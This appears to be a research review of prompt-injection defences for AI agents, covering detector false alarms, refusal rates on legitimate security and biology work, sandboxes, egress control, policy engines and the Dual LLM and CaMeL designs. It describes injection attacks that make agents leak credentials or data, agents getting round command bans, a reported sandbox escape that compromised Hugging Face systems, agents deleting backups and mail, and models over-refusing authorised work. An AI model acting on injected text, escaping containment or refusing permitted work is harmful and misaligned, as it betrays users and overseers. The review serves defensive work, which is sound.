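share of alarms that are real = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here *b* is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Shire and Kim made a similar calculation for their best detector. If one input in ten were an attack, 89.3% of its alarms would be correct, but if one in 1,000 were, only 7.0% would be. They assumed these attack rates rather than measuring them.

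In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 known attack phrases, reviewed the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million. The true number is higher because the search could only find phrases on the list. At the measured rate, if an agent read pages at random and used the classifier from the example, only about 1 alarm in 1,300 would be real.

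The first calculation therefore better fits an assistant that reads ordinary web pages, and may even be too optimistic. The 1% figure is a more plausible guess for an application whose own users have a reason to attack it, such as a tutoring app whose students want the answers. A team can check its logs for its own attack rate, though an average may hide a few people who receive far more attacks than everyone else.

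Accuracy is also a misleading measure when successful attacks are rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that in the email contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, only 0.814% of entries in the first phase and 0.337% in the second achieved everything the attacker wanted. A program that always predicted failure would be more than 99% accurate but would miss every successful attack.

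An agent's chance of triggering a false alarm grows with each output checked, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with each retry. If a classifier with a 1% false alarm rate checks 50 harmless tool outputs during a task, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-test of injection detectors, usefully reports the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged output as well as the false alarm rate per output.

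### Harmless text that looks like an attack

False alarms affect some users more than others. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test that measures how often detectors flag harmless sentences containing words that are common in attacks. To build the test, *InjecGuard* compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, removed irrelevant words, and used language models to write everyday sentences containing the remaining words. The test has 113 sentences with one of these words, 113 with two and 113 with three.

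*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports NotInject results for newer guardrails. Granite's false alarm rate rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.54%. ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms. The samples are small, with 12 sentences accounting for Granite's 10.62%. The test also contains no attacks, so it doesn't measure how well the guardrails detect them.

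Shire and Kim built a harder test from 872 harmless prompts in public datasets, choosing ones about subjects such as security, system prompts and instructions. Their best detector blocked 31.4% of these, compared with 1.2% of the harmless text in its main test. A simpler detector, whose workings they could inspect, scored a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks at 0.850. Words such as "disregard" and "instructions" raised this detector's scores.

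On the same prompts, ProtectAI's off-the-shelf detector blocked 8.3% and DeBERTa-PI, also off the shelf, blocked 82.5%. PromptGuard 2 blocked 10.2%, but it also missed most of the attacks in the main test. These figures don't estimate the false alarm rate in ordinary use, because the prompts were chosen for being about security. They are more relevant to a company whose customers regularly ask about that subject.

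Ordinary office email can also trigger false alarms. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the contest's defences on 1,000 real emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. One classifier raised no false alarms, while the other three defences wrongly flagged 4.0%, 5.0% and 5.7% of the emails. If the email assistant blocked every message that any of the four flagged, it would lose between 5.7% and 14.7% of harmless messages, depending on how often the defences flagged the same ones.

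### Blocked security and biology work

Security staff have to discuss attacks to stop them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them. The refusals came from the models themselves, not from separate classifiers.

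Explaining that the work was authorised didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Removing the mention reduced the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, Campbell and colleagues appear to have rephrased only the requests that the models had refused, so some might have succeeded on a second try without rephrasing.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put separate classifiers in front of the model to prevent misuse. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco, a seller of security products, argues in *The safety penalty* that such restrictions slow teams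 responding to live attacks.

Anthropic at first deliberately blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions. The company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the same knowledge can help people develop either vaccines or weapons, and that missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic. It chose a broad classifier to release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a better classifier. A less capable model answered the questions that triggered the classifier.

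Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing samples for clinical genetic tests. The researcher who describes this in bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) got answers from four openly available models, and an expert colleague rated two of them above the answer from the older Claude Opus 5. This was only one question and one judge, but it shows that users can get answers elsewhere when Claude refuses.

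A developer who builds on a commercial model inherits its false alarms and usually can't adjust the threshold. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so a test of the model with its safeguards on may soon be outdated.

False alarms are hardest to deal with when users aren't told about them. A user who can't tell a false alarm from a poor answer has no reason to rephrase the request or complain. Willison wrote that Anthropic originally planned to make Fable less effective at certain AI research tasks without telling users. After protests, the company made this safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

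### What a check costs in time and money

Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, measured false alarms, delay and cost on 480 synthetic messages to a programming tutor, in English and Portuguese. Of these, 369 were attacks, such as attempts to get a full solution instead of a hint, and 111 were ordinary student questions. The layered filter in the table is Maiorano's own and consists mostly of pattern matching and other ordinary code. The NeMo set-up used GPT-4.1 to judge each message.

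| Guardrail | Attacks that passed | False alarm rate | Average delay | Direct cost per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern list alone | 69.7% | 0% | 0.03 ms | $0 |
| Layered filter | 46.3% | 0% | 2.5 ms | $0 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 ms | $0 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16.2% | 1,471 ms | $12.50 |

The zero costs don't include the computers that run the checks. At a million messages a day, the NeMo set-up would cost $12,500 a day. One message in twenty also took more than about 4.7 seconds to check. An application can hide some of this delay by running the check while the main model writes its answer, but a check on a tool call has to finish before the call runs. If an agent made 20 tool calls one after another, the average delay would add up to about 29 seconds.

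Maiorano concludes that NeMo is unsuitable for the tutor, partly because of its false alarms, but the paper's results weaken that argument. With a more permissive setting, NeMo had no false alarms and let through only 2.4% of attacks, far fewer than the layered filter did. Its cost and its delay, which was about 0.2 seconds longer with this setting, are better reasons to reject it.

Zero false alarms in only 111 harmless messages is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%. The pass rates overstate the harm from attacks that get through the layered filter. When Maiorano sent on the 171 attacks that had passed it, the model provider's filter rejected 71 and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. But no later step can correct a false alarm, because a blocked student question never reaches the tutor.

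### Loosening a guardrail

Every false alarm gives someone a reason to complain, while a miss may go unnoticed, so teams are under pressure to raise the guardrail's threshold, exempt some traffic or switch it off. Nobody appears to have counted how often teams do each of these.

Raising the threshold can, up to a point, prevent false alarms while letting through few additional attacks. Maiorano set PromptGuard 2's threshold at 0.031, aiming for a false alarm rate of at most 1% on a separate set of messages, but the rate in the main test was 3.6%. A threshold of 0.05 would have removed all the false alarms and let through 40.7% of attacks instead of 38.5%. A threshold of 0.5, the default in many detectors, would have let through 56.1% without sparing any more students a false alarm.

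This works only if the false alarms have fairly low scores. In Shire and Kim's test, one version of their best detector gave nearly a third of the harmless security-related prompts a score of 0.9 or higher. They tried every threshold, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking at most 10% of the public prompts. The lowest false alarm rate they could reach at that F1 was 22.6% on average.

A filter whose alarms are 99% false may still be worth running. In the first calculation there were about 105 false alarms for each true one, so blocking makes sense if stopping an attack is worth more than 105 times as much as avoiding a false alarm. This could easily be true for a biological weapon but is unlikely for a rude chatbot reply. If the attacker can try again, however, blocking one attempt is worth less than preventing the full harm of an attack.

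Exemptions keep the guardrail in place for everyone else, but applying for one can be a burden. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic's safeguards stopped Claude Code while it was working on the security of the developer's own product. The developer objected to the exemption process, which requires users to provide an identity document, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several working days. Exempting traffic by its source is easier for the user, but if a team exempts all internal email, an attacker with one employee's password can bypass the filter.

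### Making false alarms rarer and cheaper

Narrower rules can reduce false alarms without raising the overall threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable's biology classifier to describe permitted uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but doesn't give a miss rate. The classifier still blocks professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

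Training on harmless examples that resemble attacks is less dependable. Shire and Kim added 419 such examples to their best detector's training data. The false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on prompts written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. Examples from an application's own traffic might work better, though Shire and Kim didn't test this.

Filtering text with a simple check first can reduce running costs. When Google searched the web for prompt injections, it used simple patterns to find candidate pages, then used its Gemini model to classify their intent, and people reviewed the results. Most of the text that a naive search found was harmless, including research papers and articles about prompt injection.

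In the million-request example, a second check at NeMo's price would examine only the 10,094 flagged requests and cost about $126 a day instead of $12,500. If it had the same error rates as the first check and made independent mistakes, it would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. In practice, the same harmless text may confuse both checks. The second check also can't catch an attack that the first one missed, so the first needs a low threshold.

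An application can also respond to an alarm with something milder than a block. Fable switches to a weaker model, and Maiorano's tutor offers to work through the problem step by step. The email assistant could leave a suspicious message out of its summary and tell the user where to find it. Before an unusual tool call, such as sending the profit forecast to an outside address, it could ask the user to confirm, although that only helps if the user reads the question.

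## What limits the damage when a guardrail misses?

The main alternative to better guardrails is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to restrict what the model can do afterwards. Anthropic calls the harm that remains possible the "blast radius". OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from a company that sells agents, suggests judging this by the most serious thing an agent can complete before an independent person or program has to decide. If an email assistant has full access to a mailbox, one hostile message could be enough to make it send out years of private mail and delete the originals.

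### Least privilege

An assistant with read-only access to a mailbox can't send out the profit forecast, even if the model follows a stranger's instruction to do so, because the mail server blocks the request. The assistant can still write a false summary, and it can read the whole mailbox even when its task concerns only one morning's messages. Limiting its access to recent mail would keep old contracts out of its reach.

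Permissions can also separate actions that software often bundles together. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, lets a user share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. A mailbox with that last setting would have let the agent in Summer Yue's inbox archive her messages but not delete them.

Different tools can also have different permissions. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, an agent runs under a role whose permissions apply to everything it does. AWS describes how the agent can get temporary credentials with narrower permissions for each tool. The email assistant's reading tool would then have credentials that don't allow it to send anything. But if the model can also run code in the same process, that code may still be able to use the broader role.

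Permissions can't express the purpose of a task. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that pays invoices and detects that a subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, so it can pay for a renewal even though nobody authorised it to commit the company to a new contract.

Many users may not set such limits. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 files that configure coding agents in public projects. Fewer than 1% declared permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that configure GitHub's automation service. Dai and colleagues found permission rules in about two-thirds of the agent projects they reviewed, so the software often supports limits that its users don't declare. Madatha, who works for an IT services company and proposes a tool to fill the gap, calls the under-1% result fragile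 because it rests on only 31 confirmed cases. Users may also set limits somewhere other than these files.

### Credentials outside the agent's reach

A model can't leak a password that it has never received. An agent needs a key to use its model provider's service, but a hijacked agent could send that key to an attacker. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) therefore conclude in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that developers have to hide the key even from the agent that uses it.

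Developers can keep real credentials out of the sandbox with a *proxy*, a separate program that passes requests on. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for the web version of Claude Code. Inside the sandbox, Claude has a limited credential that works only with the proxy. When Claude tries to upload code to GitHub, the proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the code is going to the agreed branch of the project. It then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

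A proxy could hold the email assistant's mail token in the same way. A hostile message then couldn't make the assistant reveal the token, so the attacker couldn't use it later or from another computer. The assistant could still send the forecast through the proxy unless another rule prevented it.

SANS Institute's webcast announcement *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of organisations ran agents with their own credentials. SANS Institute sells security training. A store of such credentials is an attractive target. LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many model providers, was attacked in March 2026. SANS Institute attributes the attack's success to LiteLLM's long-lived credentials, which had broad access and were all in one place. If a proxy issues short-lived credentials with narrow access, someone who steals them can do less with them.

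### Sandboxes

Suppose the email assistant also runs code to extract figures from attached spreadsheets. A sandbox can restrict that code to the spreadsheet, so a malicious attachment can't make it search the user's disk.

Some developers have tried lists of allowed or forbidden commands. Vyskočil and colleagues consider these insecure, citing reports of agents that got around a ban on the git command by doing the same thing from a Python script. A sandbox enforced by the operating system restricts any program the agent starts, whatever its name.

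The sandbox has to restrict both file access and network connections. Anthropic points out that an agent with an open network could send out any sensitive file it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could change the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

But the tool for sending mail usually runs outside this sandbox. If the stranger's message makes the model call that tool, isolating the spreadsheet code won't help.

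Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agent system carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Although OpenAI is assessing its own guardrails, this conclusion is a reason to keep a probabilistic check even behind a strong boundary.

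### Egress control

An egress control that allows only the company's own addresses would stop the email assistant from sending the forecast directly to a stranger, even if the model generated an instruction to do so.

This limit has to cover every way data can leave, including through image links in a chat window. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a leak in an OpenAI sandbox that still allowed DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up website addresses. The security company Check Point showed that these queries could carry user data out and commands back in, with no sign of either in the conversation. OpenAI fixed the leak in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

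Even complete egress control doesn't stop an agent from doing harm inside the company. The hijacked assistant could still send the forecast to colleagues who shouldn't see it, or send colleagues a phishing message in the user's name.

If the assistant also needs to answer customers, limiting its outside recipients to addresses the user has previously emailed would be safer than allowing replies to anyone who has written to the user, since that would include the stranger. Even with this limit, the assistant could send the wrong information to a genuine customer.

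### A policy engine that denies by default

A policy engine can enforce limits on recipients, folders and the number of messages. In 2026, security specialists from AWS and a fellow of the SANS Institute centred their guidance for companies that use agents on this control. Their main principle, quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, is "The model is never the control." They call denying tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for securing agents, and suggest implementing it with Cedar or Open Policy Agent.

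AWS has a commercial interest in this advice. Its summary, *Agentic security*, promotes several AWS security products, and AWS sponsored a session at the SANS Institute event that accompanied the guidance. But a company can deny tool calls by default without buying those products.

The engine receives the name of the tool and the details of the call, such as a recipient's address, and looks for a rule that permits it. The email assistant might have these rules:

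| Tool call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read a message | Allow if it arrived in the past day |
| Send to a colleague | Allow if the address is in the staff directory and there is no attachment |
| Send to an outside address | Ask the user if they have written to it before; otherwise refuse |
| Archive messages | Allow up to ten per request |
| Anything else | Refuse |

The last row is the default rule, which blocks any unlisted action until somebody decides otherwise. Suppose the mail provider updates its tool so that an agent can forward all new mail automatically. A list of forbidden actions written before the update wouldn't include automatic forwarding, but the default rule would still block it. OpenAI's guide warns that an update may give a read-only connection the ability to change things.

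These rules also catch a forged change to Maria's address, which a check on the user's intentions may miss. The policy engine blocks the message because the new address isn't in the directory and the user has never written to it. But it can't detect a paraphrase of the profit forecast in a permitted message.

The AWS and SANS guidance would let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high, but send high-impact actions to a person regardless of confidence. This makes sense only if fixed rules decide which actions are high-impact. If a model decides, an attacker may be able to manipulate it into classifying a bank transfer as low-impact.

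### Actions that never reach the check

A policy engine can only refuse calls that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) identifies 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compares eight set-ups, from no checks to checks in the operating system's kernel, the core that programs rely on to open files and connections.

By their analysis, five of the paths avoid every check outside the kernel. For example, a tool call can start a background program that keeps running after the call ends. The engine may approve the start, but it never receives the program's later actions. The same happens when an agent gives a job to the computer's scheduler.

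Toyoda and colleagues then ran the same 15 actions on each set-up, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what really happened. One set-up combined checks inside the agent's software with a *gateway*, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Together they checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, read credentials or opened network connections. In another set-up, a simple network block stopped the direct connections without any policy having to assess them.

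ActPlane, a kernel-level control, had almost the opposite result, checking seven of the eight other actions but none of the tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test the two approaches together, but these results suggest that the combination would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. ActPlane isn't easy to install everywhere, though. It failed to load on two other kernel versions the team tried.

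The 15 test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the findings for the other 11 come from analysis. The researchers replayed fixed actions without a language model or an attacker. "Checked" means only that an action reached a control, which might still have made the wrong decision.

If the email assistant can only request calls to a few mail tools, the developer can put the policy engine in front of all of them. An assistant that can also run programs has many more ways to act, so it needs a sandbox as well.

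### Logs, revocation and backups

After an attack, the company has to work out what happened, stop it and repair the damage. OpenAI's guide recommends recording who started each task, which agent acted, what it did and where, which approvals it had, and what changed as a result. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter. OpenAI advises against collecting everything, because the full text can contain private information.

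With good logs, the email assistant's owner could find which message had led the assistant to send the forecast, then search other mailboxes for the same message. Logs are less useful for noticing the attack. Anthropic points out that once hostile text has made an agent send out data, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Although Anthropic relies mainly on containment, it therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, and says that a small, fast classifier can do this.

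The AWS and SANS guidance recommends recording at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before tuning the rules that flag unusual behaviour. It recommends starting with the riskiest agents, but Help Net Security observes that those agents are already running while the data is collected.

Responders need to both stop an agent and cancel its access tokens. OpenAI explains that another service may still hold a valid token after a task ends, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way. Anthropic makes cancellation easier in Claude Cowork by giving each session its own token, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. The AWS and SANS guidance also recommends automatically suspending an agent when it crosses a set threshold. For the email assistant, the threshold might be 20 messages in a minute, which would limit a phishing campaign but wouldn't stop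 a single message containing the forecast.

Backups need to be in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's backups along with its live database. A separate backup of a mailbox can restore deleted messages, but it can't undo a leak once a stranger has read a profit forecast, so the company has to prevent leaks.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

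One design rule helps developers decide which of an agent's powers to remove. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions in the untrusted content, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this.

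The full email assistant has the whole trifecta, and a mailbox alone supplies both private data and untrusted content. Users can also create the combination by accident when they connect several tools to one agent. Even a single tool can be enough, as with GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public comments from strangers, access private projects and publish changes. Willison notes that companies have usually fixed reported leaks by blocking the route the data took out, but they can't do this for every combination of tools users assemble.

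The trifecta concerns only the theft of data. An agent that can delete a mailbox is dangerous even if it can't send anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the condition about sending data. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy input
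- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without supervision, such as human approval. Meta illustrates the rule with an "Email-Bot" much like the email assistant. The middle column below lists Meta's solutions, and the last column lists a weakness of each.

| Property removed | Safer version | What it leaves open |
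|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Process mail only from trusted senders | A trusted sender may forward hostile text or lose control of an account |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Run in a test environment with no real data | The assistant can't help with the user's real mail |
| External effects | Send only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves the draft | The summary may be false, or the user may approve without reading |

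Willison liked the rule because it covers more than data theft, but he objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that such an agent should have no access to systems that matter. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule consistent, but it requires the developer to know in advance which systems matter.

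An attack can also outlast the session in which it began. Anthropic warns that agents increasingly keep notes and other files between sessions, and that an injection saved in one of these files will load again each time the agent starts. A new session is therefore a clean start only if the agent carries over nothing that hostile text could have influenced.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. An assistant that reads only trusted mail could follow the rule and still delete the whole inbox, much as OpenClaw did without any attacker. Limiting the damage from such mistakes still requires least privilege and backups.

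### How Anthropic contains Claude

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it had applied these ideas to three products, and where they had failed. Willison, who often finds sandboxes too poorly documented for him to know how far to trust them, praised the account. Anthropic chose which incidents to include and gave no overall failure rate, but most of the problems it described were flaws in its own work.

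Each product uses a different form of isolation. The chat service claude.ai runs Claude's code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and discards the files afterwards. Claude can do little damage there, but it also can't work on files on the user's computer.

Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine. Its sandbox lets it read files but write only in the project folder, with no network access by default. Developers can approve exceptions because most of them understand the commands involved.

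Claude Cowork is for people who may not understand those commands, so its code runs in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Only the folders the user shares are visible inside it, and the user's credentials stay outside.

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee received a malicious prompt in what looked like a request from a colleague. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude Code sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

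Anthropic's classifiers judge an agent's actions largely by what the user wants. Here, the employee gave the instruction in good faith, and nothing in the text revealed that an attacker had written it, so a classifier had no mismatch to detect between the request and the agent's actions. A classifier could flag every transfer of credentials, but developers sometimes have good reasons to send them to another service. Rules about which files an agent can read and where it can send data apply regardless of the reason for the transfer.

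Anthropic concludes that only such limits would have worked, but it matters how a company sets them. Claude Code's sandbox normally allows Claude to read files outside the project, so the network restriction would have to stop the theft. When Claude tries to reach a new address, the sandbox can ask the user for permission, and an employee who has just pasted the attacker's prompt may well agree, so a block that employees can't override would be safer.

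The leak from Claude Cowork went through a permitted address. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in a shared folder could contain hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its egress control allowed the upload.

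The virtual machine worked as intended, because Claude read only files that the user had shared and contacted only an approved address. The mistake was treating approval of an address as approval of everything anyone can do there. Anthropic added a proxy that lets through only requests with the session's own token, so Claude can no longer use an attacker's key. The email assistant could have the same problem if it can save attachments to a popular cloud storage service, because an attacker can open an account there too.

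In the Cowork leak, a proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. The company says the established isolation software in its products has been dependable. Claude Code also had three flaws in Anthropic's own start-up code, which could run an attacker's commands before the user had agreed to trust a project. Widely used isolation software has been attacked and repaired for years, so a team should write as little of its own as it can. But every team has to write some code to connect these parts, and that code needs the closest review.

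Isolation caused another problem that Anthropic hadn't expected. Many companies install software on employees' computers to detect signs of an attack, and this software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

### What tight limits cost

Vyskočil and colleagues, who favour strong isolation, argue that coding agents are valuable because they can run tests, correct their own errors, look things up online and install missing software without asking. An agent with no network access loses much of this. Isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic originally ran all of Cowork's agent software inside a virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. It then moved the part that communicates with the model outside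 the machine and left code execution inside.

OpenAI's guide warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. It recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what would justify an exception. It also suggests starting with a narrow purpose and adding powers as evidence grows that the limits work.

Confining an agent to a sandbox can sometimes give it more freedom. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often in a sandbox, because it could work there without approval for each step. This works well for coding, where an agent can do most of its work on a copy of a project and a person decides what to publish.

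This approach works less well for an email assistant, which needs a real mailbox and has to read messages from strangers. Vyskočil and colleagues think that they can make coding agents safe enough this way, but that nobody can yet do the same for general-purpose agents, which need their users' real accounts to be useful.

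## Can an agent be built so that the text it reads cannot redirect it?

An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, but one model can read them while another decides what to do next. Several designs use this separation to keep untrusted text from influencing the choice of actions. A hostile message can then fool a model without gaining control of any tool, even if no classifier recognises it as an attack. In tests, the strictest of these designs have stopped nearly all hijacking, but their agents also complete fewer tasks.

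### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A *controller*, which is ordinary software, passes requests and results between them.

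If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model first requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, without having read either the email or the summary.

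An emailed instruction to delete the mailbox therefore reaches only a model that can't delete anything. This works only if the controller never passes the quarantined model's free text to the privileged one, because that text could contain an attack. Willison makes an exception for answers that code can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through undoes the protection. The pattern also treats whatever the user types as trusted, including hostile text copied from a web page. An attacker who hijacks the quarantined model can still make it write a summary meant to persuade the user to do something harmful.

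Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another weakness. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Hostile text in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address, and the controller will then send the document there, even though the plan itself hasn't changed.

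### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with this by recording where every value came from. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a program, as Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Consider a request from Schulhoff's essay. The user wants the assistant to read today's mail and forward any operational messages to the chief of staff. In simplified form, the program might be:

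```
chief = find_in_directory("chief of staff")
for message in get_emails("today"):
    operational = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Is this about operations?", message, answer=bool)
    if operational:
        forward_email(message, to=chief)
```

The model writes this before the assistant fetches any mail, so nothing in the mail can influence which steps the program contains.

Ordinary software called an *interpreter* then runs the plan step by step. It labels every value with a *capability*, a record of the value's sources and of who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their sources. Here, `operational` derives from an email, possibly from a stranger, and `chief` comes from the staff directory.

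Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies it. For this assistant, the policy could permit forwarding only if the address came from the user or the staff directory. Unlike an ordinary policy engine, a CaMeL policy can check how the agent got an address as well as what the address is.

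Suppose one of today's messages contains an instruction for the assistant to send the profit forecast to an outside address. The quarantined model has to read that message to classify it as operational or not, and the text may well cause it to misclassify the message. But the model can output only yes or no, and the program has no step that sends anything to an outside address.

| What an attacker might want to change | Can a hostile message change it? |
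|---|---|
| Whether the assistant forwards that message | Yes, by making junk look operational |
| What the chief of staff reads | Yes, the message can contain lies, or an injection aimed at the chief of staff's own assistant |
| Whether the assistant forwards other people's messages | No, because the quarantined model reads each message separately |
| Who receives the messages | No, because the address comes from the directory |
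| Whether the assistant does something else, such as deleting mail | No, because the program has no such step |

If the user had asked for a summary, hostile text could have falsified it. If the user had wanted the mail sent to an address Maria gave in a message, hostile text could have changed the address. The changed address's capability would show that it came from an email, so under this policy the interpreter would refuse or ask the user. It would do the same with Maria's correct address, because the policy checks only where an address came from.

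### The dispute over CaMeL

Schulhoff argued that CaMeL fails on the forwarding request. In his account, CaMeL uses the request to decide which permissions the agent needs before the agent starts. Summarizing mail requires only permission to read it, but forwarding mail also requires permission to send it, so a hostile message could make the agent leak data.

Schulhoff withdrew this argument in his February 2026 note, and the program above shows why it fails. The assistant can send mail, but the model that reads the mail can't call the sending tool or choose the address.

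His objection does apply to a simpler defence. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested one in which a model removes unneeded tools before a task begins. It reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20, a large improvement but not a guarantee.

Two of Schulhoff's other objections don't depend on his mistake. He argued that finer permissions would be too complex for most engineering teams, and that nobody can always know in advance what a task will need. In a passage that Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues themselves list the work of writing and maintaining policies among CaMeL's limitations.

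### Six ways to restrict an agent

Developers can get some of this protection without a special interpreter. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they ask which narrower agents can. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns:

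| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Almost nothing, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines with the rest | Misrepresent the document that contains it |
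| Two models | The privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | Falsify the quarantined model's answers |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

Map-reduce suits an agent that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, so malicious text in a file can get that file misclassified as an invoice but can't make the agent look for other files. Context minimisation protects against manipulation by the user. A car buyer might try to talk a sales chatbot into a huge discount, but if the application turns the buyer's request into a database search and then deletes the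 request, the buyer's text can't influence the model when it writes the quote.

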